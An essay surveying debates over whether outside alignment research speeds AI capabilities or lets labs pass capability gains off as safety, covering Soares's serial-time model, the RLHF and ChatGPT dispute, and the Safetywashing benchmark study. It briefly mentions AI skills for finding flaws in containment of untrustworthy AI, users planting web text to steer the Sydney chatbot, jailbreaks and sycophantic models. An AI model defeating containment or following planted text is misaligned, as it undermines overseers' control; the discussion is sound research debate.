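# Do outside alignment researchers do harm by helping AI labs? The arguments from capabilities externalities and lab capture

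## What is the objection to safety research that labs can use?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Some work inside labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work outside, at universities, non-profits and small companies, or alone on grants. Labs spend most of their effort on training better models and selling access to them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts the safety team at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. But labs do publish alignment research, and outsiders often extend it, test it, or contribute work that the labs later use.

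Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. A language model trained only to predict text is not yet very good at answering questions, so labs train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the lab trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, and labs now use it to make products. Paul Christiano, who did some of that work at OpenAI, has defended it at length.

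Complementary research is work done outside the labs that extends or improves methods the labs already use. Its opposite is a neglected agenda, a line of alignment research that labs are not pursuing and have little commercial reason to. In one 2024 count of safety papers from leading AI companies, 39% were about better human feedback, 24% about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and 13% about robustness (good behaviour in unusual situations). An outsider who improves human feedback is therefore adding to an area the labs already research heavily, unlike most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goals and reasoning in idealised agents.

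Critics of complementary research make two objections. The first is that safety research labs can use may also speed up capabilities (what a model can do, whether or not it does what people want), leaving less time to solve alignment. This side effect is called a capabilities externality. The second objection is lab capture, in which jobs, money, access and prestige give labs influence over what outside researchers study, say and count as safety. Either problem can occur without the other. A researcher with no ties to any lab could publish a training trick that speeds up capabilities, while another could drop an important question to do less important work that a lab will fund, even if that work doesn't speed up capabilities.

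*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, argues that alignment researchers helped advance the frontier at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that money, prestige and closeness to power distorted their reasoning about whether they should. As an example, the author describes once downvoting a forum post that criticized AI companies, for fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. The rest of this section covers the first argument, about capabilities externalities.

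### Soares's serial-time argument

People who do complementary research usually concede that it advances capabilities somewhat, but they defend it as differential progress, meaning that it advances alignment more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long done theoretical alignment work, argued in 2022 that this defence fails in most cases where people use it. A ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress treats all alignment work as interchangeable, which Soares thinks is a mistake.

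In his toy model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into chunks of five person-years that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people would finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each. These four can also be done at the same time, but each takes at least 25 years however many people work on it, because every step depends on the one before.

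Suppose that AGI is 26 years away and that forty competent people work on alignment. Four of them take the serial chunks, which need 25 years, and the other 36 do five short chunks each, one after another, which also takes 25 years. The field succeeds with a year to spare. Now suppose that a research programme would complete all 900 person-years of the parallel work but bring AGI two years closer. The field would then fail however many people joined it, because the serial chunks take 25 years and only 24 would remain. It would fail even though the programme supplies 90% of the alignment research needed and uses up only two of the 26 years, or about 8%, a ratio of nearly twelve to one in alignment's favour. The field could have done the parallel work without the programme, and it cannot recover the two lost years.

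As a rule of thumb, Soares counts research as parallel if it stays close to observing present systems, since many people can observe at once, and as serial if it needs new concepts. He cites general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which each seem to him to have needed someone to withdraw and think for years. He also cites fields that had to wait for a new generation to see past the framings of the old one. He approves of agent foundations research, even where it might advance capabilities, because he thinks it makes progress on the serial part.

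The conclusion follows only if all of these hold:

1. Some necessary alignment work is serial, and no amount of labour, human or artificial, compresses it.
2. Enough people would do the parallel work in time without the programme.
3. The programme adds only to the parallel work, and does nothing to shorten the serial work.
4. The programme brings AGI closer by an amount that matters.
5. AGI would otherwise have arrived just late enough for the serial work to finish.

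In Soares's model, losing two years turns success into failure only if AGI would otherwise have come between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI is 40 years off, the serial work still gets done, and if it is ten years off, the work was never going to finish. For someone who spreads their guesses evenly over the next fifty years, that is a 4% chance of turning success into failure, to be weighed against the chance that the extra parallel work turns failure into success. Soares partly anticipates this. His own median forecast for AGI is sooner than the decades his model requires, but he says that when he imagines things going well, he imagines more time. That is a coherent way to reason, but it means that losing two years lowers the chance of success by some percentage points rather than being "a death sentence".

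The most disputed assumption is that long serial chunks exist. Christiano has said that he disagrees with it and that Soares gives no real evidence for it. The historical analogies are some evidence, but they are weak evidence for any particular number of years, and they come from fields where nobody had machines to help with the thinking.

### The general replies

The size of the speed-up is a separate matter, and here the defenders have a calculation. It came in answer to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), in which the AI safety company argued that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10% should regard speeding up public progress towards it as obviously bad, and should demand unusually strong evidence before making an exception. Christiano replied that the critics needed numbers, and proposed three:

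- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He took 1% to 10%.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore side effects, as a fraction of what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He took 10.

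The harm from side effects, as a share of the good the safety work does, is then A × B × C, or between 1% and 10%. Christiano's estimate was nearer 1%, because research is only part of what drives AI forward, along with chips, investment and experience with products.

He said the real disagreement was about B. It seemed to him that many people in the safety community put B at 100%, and at 1,000% for good alignment work. With B at 100%, the harm is between 10% and 100% of the benefit. With B at 1,000%, the harm is one to ten times the benefit, so the work at best breaks even. Soares's argument is about C instead. If the field is short of serial time, losing a month does far more harm than ten months of parallel research can make up for, and a small A and B no longer show that the benefit outweighs the harm.

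Safety-minded people helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic and to build their models. If that counts as the safety community's doing, the community's share of AI progress over the past decade was substantial. Christiano answers that the large accelerations, above all GPT-3, were not by-products of safety research but came from people who deliberately set out to advance capabilities and thought it wise. The distinction is fair, and it narrows the externality objection. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about capture, since those people also gave safety as a reason.

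A second reply is that labs would soon have done any commercially useful work themselves, since they have every incentive to. Conjecture doubted this because, before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and the market put little pressure on them, so an idea that looked obvious to an insider could go unused for a long time. And if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, the small accelerations would add up.

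Even when a lab would have done the same work anyway, that redundancy is a weaker defence of outside research than its proponents tend to want. A project should be judged by its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose that a lab would have found the same method six months later. The outsider has then brought forward both the safety benefit and the capabilities gain by six months. Redundancy reduces both together and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. It counts in favour of a project only if the labs would soon have produced the commercially valuable part without help, but would not have produced the part that matters for safety.

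Defenders also argue that a researcher who avoided every topic useful to labs would give up much of the field. Christiano said that almost any real progress on robustness, honesty or interpretability makes AI more valuable, because unreliable systems and systems that confidently assert falsehoods are hard to sell. He guessed that ruling out 30% of possible safety topics would set safety back at least two to four times as much as cutting all safety work by 30%, since the displaced researchers would crowd into the remaining topics. Others replied that he was conflating commercial value with general capability. Work on resisting adversarial inputs or detecting hidden backdoors may help sales without making a model more intelligent. They also favoured a strict habit of avoiding side effects over weighing each case, arguing that people with careers at stake will judge badly, and this argument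 has some force whether or not the first one holds.

Safety methods only help if somebody uses them. If an aligned model costs no more to build than an unaligned one and works a little better, companies will adopt the method without being persuaded or legally required to. This is probably the best argument for complementary research as such. But the more profitable a method is, the more likely it is that a lab would have invented it anyway, which would make the outside work redundant.

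### A test case: making models better at alignment research

A dispute from 2026 complicates these arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presented a set of tests for reasoning about questions that experiment and proof cannot settle, such as those in philosophy, decision theory and much of AI strategy. Four of its six authors work at Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation, and two at Anthropic, so this is straightforwardly complementary research. They hope that AI will take over much of the work of reducing AI risk, and that selectively improving the relevant skills will make this happen sooner relative to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Cooper said that later posts would argue the case properly.

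If the hope is sound, Soares's first assumption fails, because he takes conceptual work to be serial and a fast enough machine might do it in less time. Suppose, on his numbers, that the field needs 25 years of conceptual research, that AGI is 24 years away, and that AI doubles the pace of this research in the last three. The field then gets 21 years at the ordinary pace and the equivalent of six more, 27 in all, and finishes. But if the same improvement in AI also brings AGI three years closer, the field gets 18 and six, and falls a year short. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI can be made better at conceptual research without also bringing AGI closer.

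A critic on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, thinks that work on automating alignment research mostly cannot avoid advancing capabilities too. Present models have poor judgment, handle messy conceptual questions badly and are unreliable where nobody can check the answer, and these failings hold back AI research and development as well as alignment research. Techniques also spread. Asking a model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers, and it led to the reasoning models that labs now build. *What just happened?* argues that if people had been trying to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models themselves. The critic adds that if the alignment work is easy and overlaps with capabilities work, it is hard to believe that no easy gains in capabilities remain.

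The reply is almost certainly Caspar Oesterheld's, since its writer mentions building the team's decision theory dataset, which is Oesterheld's. He grants some overlap but denies that it is large. He says that one of the last speakers of Ainu could make models much better at Ainu, including at ethical debate in it, without making them much better at ethical debate in English. He adds that much of the useful work doesn't involve new techniques. For example, recording philosophers' conversations as training data would do little for chip design or coding. He also argues that labs already work so hard on generic skills that outsiders can add almost nothing. In a companion post, "A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs", he argues more generally that the side effects of the work are small relative to its benefits.

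The redundancy here is lopsided, because the labs are already working on the harmful part and neglecting the useful part. Oesterheld reports that capabilities researchers often reject his proposed philosophy datasets as too far from what customers do, which supports his argument. The team's own results support it less. Cooper and colleagues found that some companies' strongest general models were not their best on the index, so the skills are slightly separate from general ability. But scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024 as general models improved, and the team loosely expects the largest of its three tests to start saturating within about a year. A test can saturate before the underlying skill is good enough, but if ordinary progress is producing much of the improvement, outside work brings it forward by months, which reduces both the benefit and the harm.

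The critic also has an objection that does not depend on side effects. Before people hand alignment research to AI, they must be able to trust it and also find it competent. The critic expects trust to be harder to get, because competence will probably improve anyway as models become more capable. Oesterheld answers that current models are aligned enough that making them more competent would make them more useful, and assumes that this will stay roughly true for some time. Neither the critic nor Oesterheld has much evidence about the models that would matter most.

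Oesterheld thinks the critic should worry instead that outsiders will accidentally improve skills that would help an AI take power from people but have little commercial use. One example is finding flaws in the arrangements meant to contain an untrustworthy AI. No lab is trying hard to train these skills, so an outsider's contribution would not be redundant and could make a large difference.

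## Did research on human feedback speed up AI?

RLHF is the usual example of a capabilities externality because OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Christiano did his early work on RLHF as an OpenAI employee, so the case applies to outside researchers only by analogy. An outsider could have published the method but not built it into OpenAI's models. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, and in 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company.

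Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) describes how RLHF developed from 2017 to 2020. Before then, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on human judgments, because they are expensive to collect. He considered using simulated judgments to show that training would work with a practical number of them. His manager Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people's judgments from the start, and the project went surprisingly well. An attempt with a language model in mid-2017 looked too weak to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, then built a team that had RLHF working on language models by 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Some of his colleagues then applied it, which led to InstructGPT,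 a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano wanted RLHF mainly as a first step. He had more hope for methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, and iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them oversee a stronger AI. Both also train a model on expensive human judgments, so nobody could try them until RLHF, the simpler method, worked. He adds that few people believe warnings about how RLHF will eventually fail until somebody has built it, and that researchers learn more by studying a working system than by arguing about a hypothetical one.

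He thinks the work did little harm. In his view, RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix the obvious problems. It would matter more as models improved, but by then other people would almost certainly have developed it. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, where potential progress builds up unused and may later happen quickly.

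He does not count every improvement to RLHF as alignment research. He thinks each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure. He is interested, for example, in models that seem to have information they don't give their users, and in questions whose answers people can't easily judge.

Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote with some "wild" guesses about his own effect. His work on RLHF and early language models probably put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not the top ten. He may have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days).

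### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied under Christiano's post that he was very confused by the remark about the bottom line, given ChatGPT's recent success. He guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that others would have done the work soon because, he said, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF since GPT-3 came out, except Anthropic. He left Anthropic out because many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI.

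Christiano thought $10 billion was far too high. He argued that ChatGPT drew attention because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. In his view, ChatGPT therefore brought investment forward, and its effect should be measured by how many dollars it moved and by how long. He also objected that if every event of this size got so much credit, the effects would add up to many times the real variation in AI investment.

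Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023, including spending inside companies like Google, at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that it could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. This share seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product yet.

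Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and was probably happy to accept the figure on that definition. He also corrected his own objection about how the effects add up. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, because the squares of independent effects add up, rather than the effects themselves.

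They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up AGI. Christiano estimated that an increase of 2% to 5% in total investment would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending does, and he gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He also worried that the entry of Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder, an effect that an estimate in weeks leaves out.

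These estimates are for the effect of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of that effect. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which is at least four to eight weeks on his figures. Christiano's figure for RLHF would be a small fraction of his one to four weeks for ChatGPT. The few days in Christiano's footnote are a separate estimate for one person's work over several years, including work on language models.

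In his dispute with Conjecture, Christiano proposed a ten-to-one exchange rate between capabilities and safety. Taking that as a rough guide, a few days of acceleration cancel out one or two months of safety progress, and RLHF research could easily have produced that much safety progress. But four to eight weeks of acceleration would cancel out 40 to 80 weeks, and it is much less clear that RLHF brought safety research forward by nine months or more.

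### Would supervised fine-tuning have done nearly as well?

Habryka thought this was probably the crux. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Habryka expected good examples to be much harder to produce, and thought this method gave a company less control over details, such as whether a chatbot said controversial things. He believed that controversial statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that those chatbots had failed mostly because their underlying models were far weaker.

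Two of OpenAI's models allow a nearly direct comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and used RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested "real but modest effects". This supports him less than it seems to, because the older model had already learned from human ratings, so the comparison is between two ways of using human feedback. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data. Users' impressions are also inconclusive. One commenter found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, while another found it about as good as text-davinci-003, which had come out only a few days before ChatGPT.

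Habryka thought he had better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot known as Sydney. It behaved so erratically that he called it "economically unviable". He was relying on a guess by Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, that Microsoft had used supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. Even if the guess was right, Microsoft may just have done the fine-tuning badly. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 did not. Sydney also searched the web, where users planted text to steer it.

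Richard Ngo, who wrote *What just happened?*, also cites Sydney, and states as fact that it had no RLHF. His other evidence is OpenAI's report that its labellers preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. OpenAI's sentence does not mention supervised fine-tuning, which Ngo adds in brackets, citing a figure in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI had put InstructGPT through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, so if the larger model was plain GPT-3, the result shows the combined effect of both steps. Only a comparison with a model given only supervised fine-tuning would isolate the effect of RLHF. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, suggested that the result was probably inflated in any case, since OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please its labellers. Ngo later agreed that correcting for this could bring the figure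 "a long way down".

He also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But Hassabis was comparing RLHF with "raw networks", which nobody in this dispute thinks would have made a good product.

One commenter under Christiano's post guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives bad ones. That would fit both the modest gains of text-davinci-003 and the trouble with Sydney. It would also somewhat support Habryka's argument, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries a great deal about its worst answers. A ChatGPT fine-tuned only with supervised learning would probably still have impressed people, but OpenAI might have released it later or restricted it more.

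### Alignment researchers and language models

Christiano told Habryka that the strongest argument that safety-minded people had done harm concerned their role in training language models, and that RLHF mattered less. Much of Ngo's essay is about that role. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, arguing in large part that alignment research needed stronger models. Irving supported him. Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

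According to Ngo, who worked at both companies, DeepMind's leaders paid little attention to the first GPT models until Irving arrived and persuaded them to take language models seriously. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the internet, also contributed to ChatGPT. Several alignment researchers worked on it because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". This slightly weakens Christiano's defence that ChatGPT's conversational format and ease of use mattered more than RLHF. If he is right, part of the credit goes to WebGPT, which its staff had also justified as alignment research.

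The argument that somebody else would have done the work anyway is weaker because the other people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who might have built a chatbot like ChatGPT were often alignment researchers too, and they reasoned the same way. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone who would have adopted RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from the work if people had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. If alignment researchers could replace one another but outsiders could not replace them all, Christiano's estimate of a few days could be correct even if alignment researchers as a group had a much larger effect.

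It is hard to say how much larger. One commenter on Ngo's essay estimates that the AI safety community sped up AI by two to four years at most, because he or she thinks companies with no interest in safety were already scaling up. Nobody gives a calculation for such a figure. Most of the acceleration would come from people who had a lab's computers and budget, so it is a much better argument against helping a lab build larger models than against publishing alignment methods from outside.

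### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that, without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly, so a delay would have gained little. He would prefer that companies already be spending $10 billion to train a model when AI becomes transformative, rather than $1 billion, because a company that spends less has more room to scale up suddenly. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous, so he wants that period to last as long as possible.

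Suppose that getting through the dangerous period takes twelve months with today's chips, and that the world's stock of chips doubles every two years. After a four-year delay there would be four times as many chips, and the same progress might take only three months. The delay would then add 48 months before the dangerous period and shorten the period itself by nine. For the loss to cancel more than half of the gain, which is roughly what Christiano claims, each month in the dangerous period must be worth at least 2.7 earlier ones. Someone who thinks late research is much more valuable could accept that, but someone who agrees with Soares about serial time would not.

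Ngo's simplest objection is that progress builds on itself, so earlier work usually lets people do more later. He also accuses safety researchers of assuming that, whatever they want to speed up, something else will limit progress. One wants better algorithms and counts on a shortage of chips, another wants more investment, and together their arguments support speeding up everything. Chips are a poor limit to rely on, because success in AI attracts money to make more of them. If ChatGPT led companies to buy four times as many chips, the dangerous period in the example above would last three months even without a delay.

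Ngo's last objection concerns a software-only singularity, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI without needing more chips. He doesn't expect one, but he points out that many people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take the idea seriously. If they are right, he argues, all the work justified as a way to reduce a hardware overhang has been bringing the singularity closer.

A defender in the thread replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Everyone agreed that acceleration would make dangerous AI arrive sooner. The claim was that progress would then be slower at each level of capability, including in a software-only singularity, where AI systems doing research on fewer chips would make slower progress. I think the logic is right. But the defender conceded that impressive AI might attract enough investment in hardware to undo the benefit. Another commenter, who once found the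 argument extremely convincing, now doubts that delaying language models by four years would have made later progress much faster.

The overhang argument can't change the result much for RLHF alone. If avoiding RLHF would have delayed AI by only days or weeks, that delay would have created only a small overhang.

### What did the speed-up buy?

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI on tasks that are hard for them to check), replied to Ngo that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place. He therefore accepts that he should change what he does if those choices made things worse. Marks considers the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". He still thinks RLHF was the right first step, because if researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate had helped or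 the model had simply benefited from human judgments.

This assumes that the later steps would follow, but RLHF was less useful as a stepping stone than Christiano had hoped. He told Habryka that the most compelling objection was that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He said researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suited smaller models. Ngo is harsher, saying that to a first approximation the next step "never came".

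Marks mainly objects that Ngo counts the harms of alignment research but assumes its benefits are close to nothing. Marks says today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage and mostly don't because they refrain from it. He adds that many of them reason in ordinary language that people can monitor, and that they are somewhat useful on tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically. He credits much of this to the decision to build AI from language models. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of them to luck. Another commenter objects that companies could not have sold such capable models if the models had behaved badly, so fewer would be in use without the alignment work. On this view, the good behaviour Marks values also helped speed up the industry.

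The objection is good, but some benefit remains. Companies sometimes release models with serious faults, as Microsoft did with Sydney, and some improvements in behaviour must have made models safer without affecting whether companies released them. Marks himself says he does not know how to weigh the benefits against the harms, and Ngo thinks nobody can do it reliably.

Ngo criticises researchers for reasoning in a way that let them justify whatever they already wanted to do, but he does not claim to know that accelerating AI was bad for the world. He notes that Christiano's defence of RLHF, published two months after ChatGPT came out, did not originally mention ChatGPT. That was a serious omission, but it is evidence more about the quality of the defence than about the effects of the research. Ngo also moved a little towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time" after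 a commenter told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field and a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had expected the method to break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured how far they could go.

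## Can capability gains be presented as safety progress?

Outside research could do harm even without speeding up AI, by helping a lab pass off ordinary product development as safety work. Scholl (2022) proposed calling this "safetywashing" in a LessWrong post of that name, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies advertise environmental virtues they lack. Scholl expected that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would make their projects look friendlier to alignment than they were. One company had already described training AI to use every API (an interface that connects one piece of software to another) as the "safest path to general intelligence".

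The comparison with greenwashing is imperfect because anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, whereas people disagree about what makes AI safe. An accusation of safetywashing may therefore be just a disagreement about research. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, suggested in a comment on Scholl's post that researchers who claim to reduce catastrophic risk should fill in a questionnaire explaining how. A critic of such questionnaires expected them to make matters worse, because an author can find some way that almost any AI paper helps.

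Outside researchers can contribute to safetywashing without meaning to. Suppose they write a test of truthfulness and argue that it matters for safety. A lab then trains a bigger model, which scores higher on the test because it gets more questions right in general. The lab can truthfully report progress on safety and add that independent experts chose the measure, even though it has done nothing for safety that it would not have done anyway.

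Hendrycks later had the idea of settling the matter by measurement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models score better on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) simply because they are more capable. The paper also describes how safetywashing happens: people tend to count anything by a famous safety researcher as safety work, labs report flattering scores when the public or regulators press them, and researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. A researcher with no ties to a lab can be the famous name or write the grant application.

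### How the measurement works

Ren and colleagues used 27 base models, which companies had trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, which companies had trained further to hold conversations. All were models that anyone could download. The method has five steps:

1. Run the models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. Put the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
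2. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights that makes the models' weighted totals vary the most. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score.
4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. This compares only the order of the models. It is 100% if the two orders are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.
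5. Do the same with training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training each model, in place of the capabilities score.

The first principal component explained 78.3% of the variance in capability scores among base models and 70.8% among chat models, so a single number captures most of the differences. The researchers used published compute figures where they existed and otherwise estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. They had compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

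Here is a small example with invented scores for five models:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | −2.06 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 50 | −0.50 | 34 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 45 | −0.35 | 33 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 55 | 0.85 | 41 | 45 |
| E | 60 | 65 | 2.06 | 52 | 50 |

Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean in maths and 1.50 below it in knowledge. The method always gives two benchmarks that rise together a weight of 0.707 each, so A's capabilities score is 0.707 × (−1.41 − 1.50) = −2.06.

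The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking matches the capabilities ranking except that B and C swap places, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), S is 22 and the correlation is −10%. A company could expect a more capable model to do better on this truthfulness test, but not to be harder to jailbreak.

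### What Ren and colleagues found

About half of the real safety benchmarks had high correlations with capabilities. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a grading model rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer to another model's | 62.1% | 61.5% |
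| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

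Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for the argument about RLHF, because they measure roughly what RLHF trains for. A lab could raise either score by building a more capable model and call the result better alignment. But Chatbot Arena's 62.1% correlation with the capabilities score is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Eleven of the twelve capability benchmarks had correlations of at least 80%, and the exception, a maths test, had 61.5%, about the same as Chatbot Arena.

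It is harder for a lab to present capability gains as safety progress on benchmarks where more capable models score worse. The weapons-knowledge benchmark shows this pattern almost by construction, because it is a knowledge test with the scores reversed. The sycophancy result, in which the more capable models agreed with users more, is more informative.

The researchers also wanted to show that verbal arguments don't reliably identify which benchmarks measure something other than capability. People give much the same reasons for all research on adversarial robustness (good behaviour when someone is trying to make a model fail). But scores on a benchmark of deliberately tricky questions about short texts had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while the correlations for all three jailbreak benchmarks were negative. For image models, the correlation was also high for naturally confusing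 photographs (97.9%) but negative for images that an attacker had subtly altered (−41.8%).

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the first scores better only because it is right more often. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

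Labs sometimes use the wrong measure of safety. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions, where a biased model may fall back on stereotypes, and others where the text gives the answer. Its makers presented the second kind as a comparison for the first, and scores on the second kind had a correlation of 76.8% with capabilities. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported higher scores on these questions as evidence of safety.

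The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" recommends that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report how strongly its scores correlate with general capabilities, and try to design benchmarks for which that correlation is low. It also recommends that labs stop claiming safety improvements unless they have made differential progress on safety.

### What the correlations can and cannot show

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of the paper, drew several criticisms. One commenter pointed out that more capable models also tend to be newer, so their developers may have given them more safety training, which could produce the correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with the right safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not show causation and depend on the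 choice of models. The researcher defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow, and thought they made most sense among models trained with similar techniques.

Companies do most safety training after the base model stage, but base models' scores still correlated with capability at 69.7% on TruthfulQA, 64.2% on MT-Bench and 90.5% on QuALITY. Later safety training therefore can't explain most of the overlap. For jailbreaks that people wrote, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. More capable base models are presumably better at doing what a harmful prompt asks, while companies have trained chat models to refuse. If so, the weak correlation among chat models combines two strong opposing effects and doesn't show that capability is irrelevant.

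The samples are also small. Even if the 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. They weren't independent, since eight came from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5. The most extreme results are probably reliable, but the dividing line between "low" and "high" correlations isn't.

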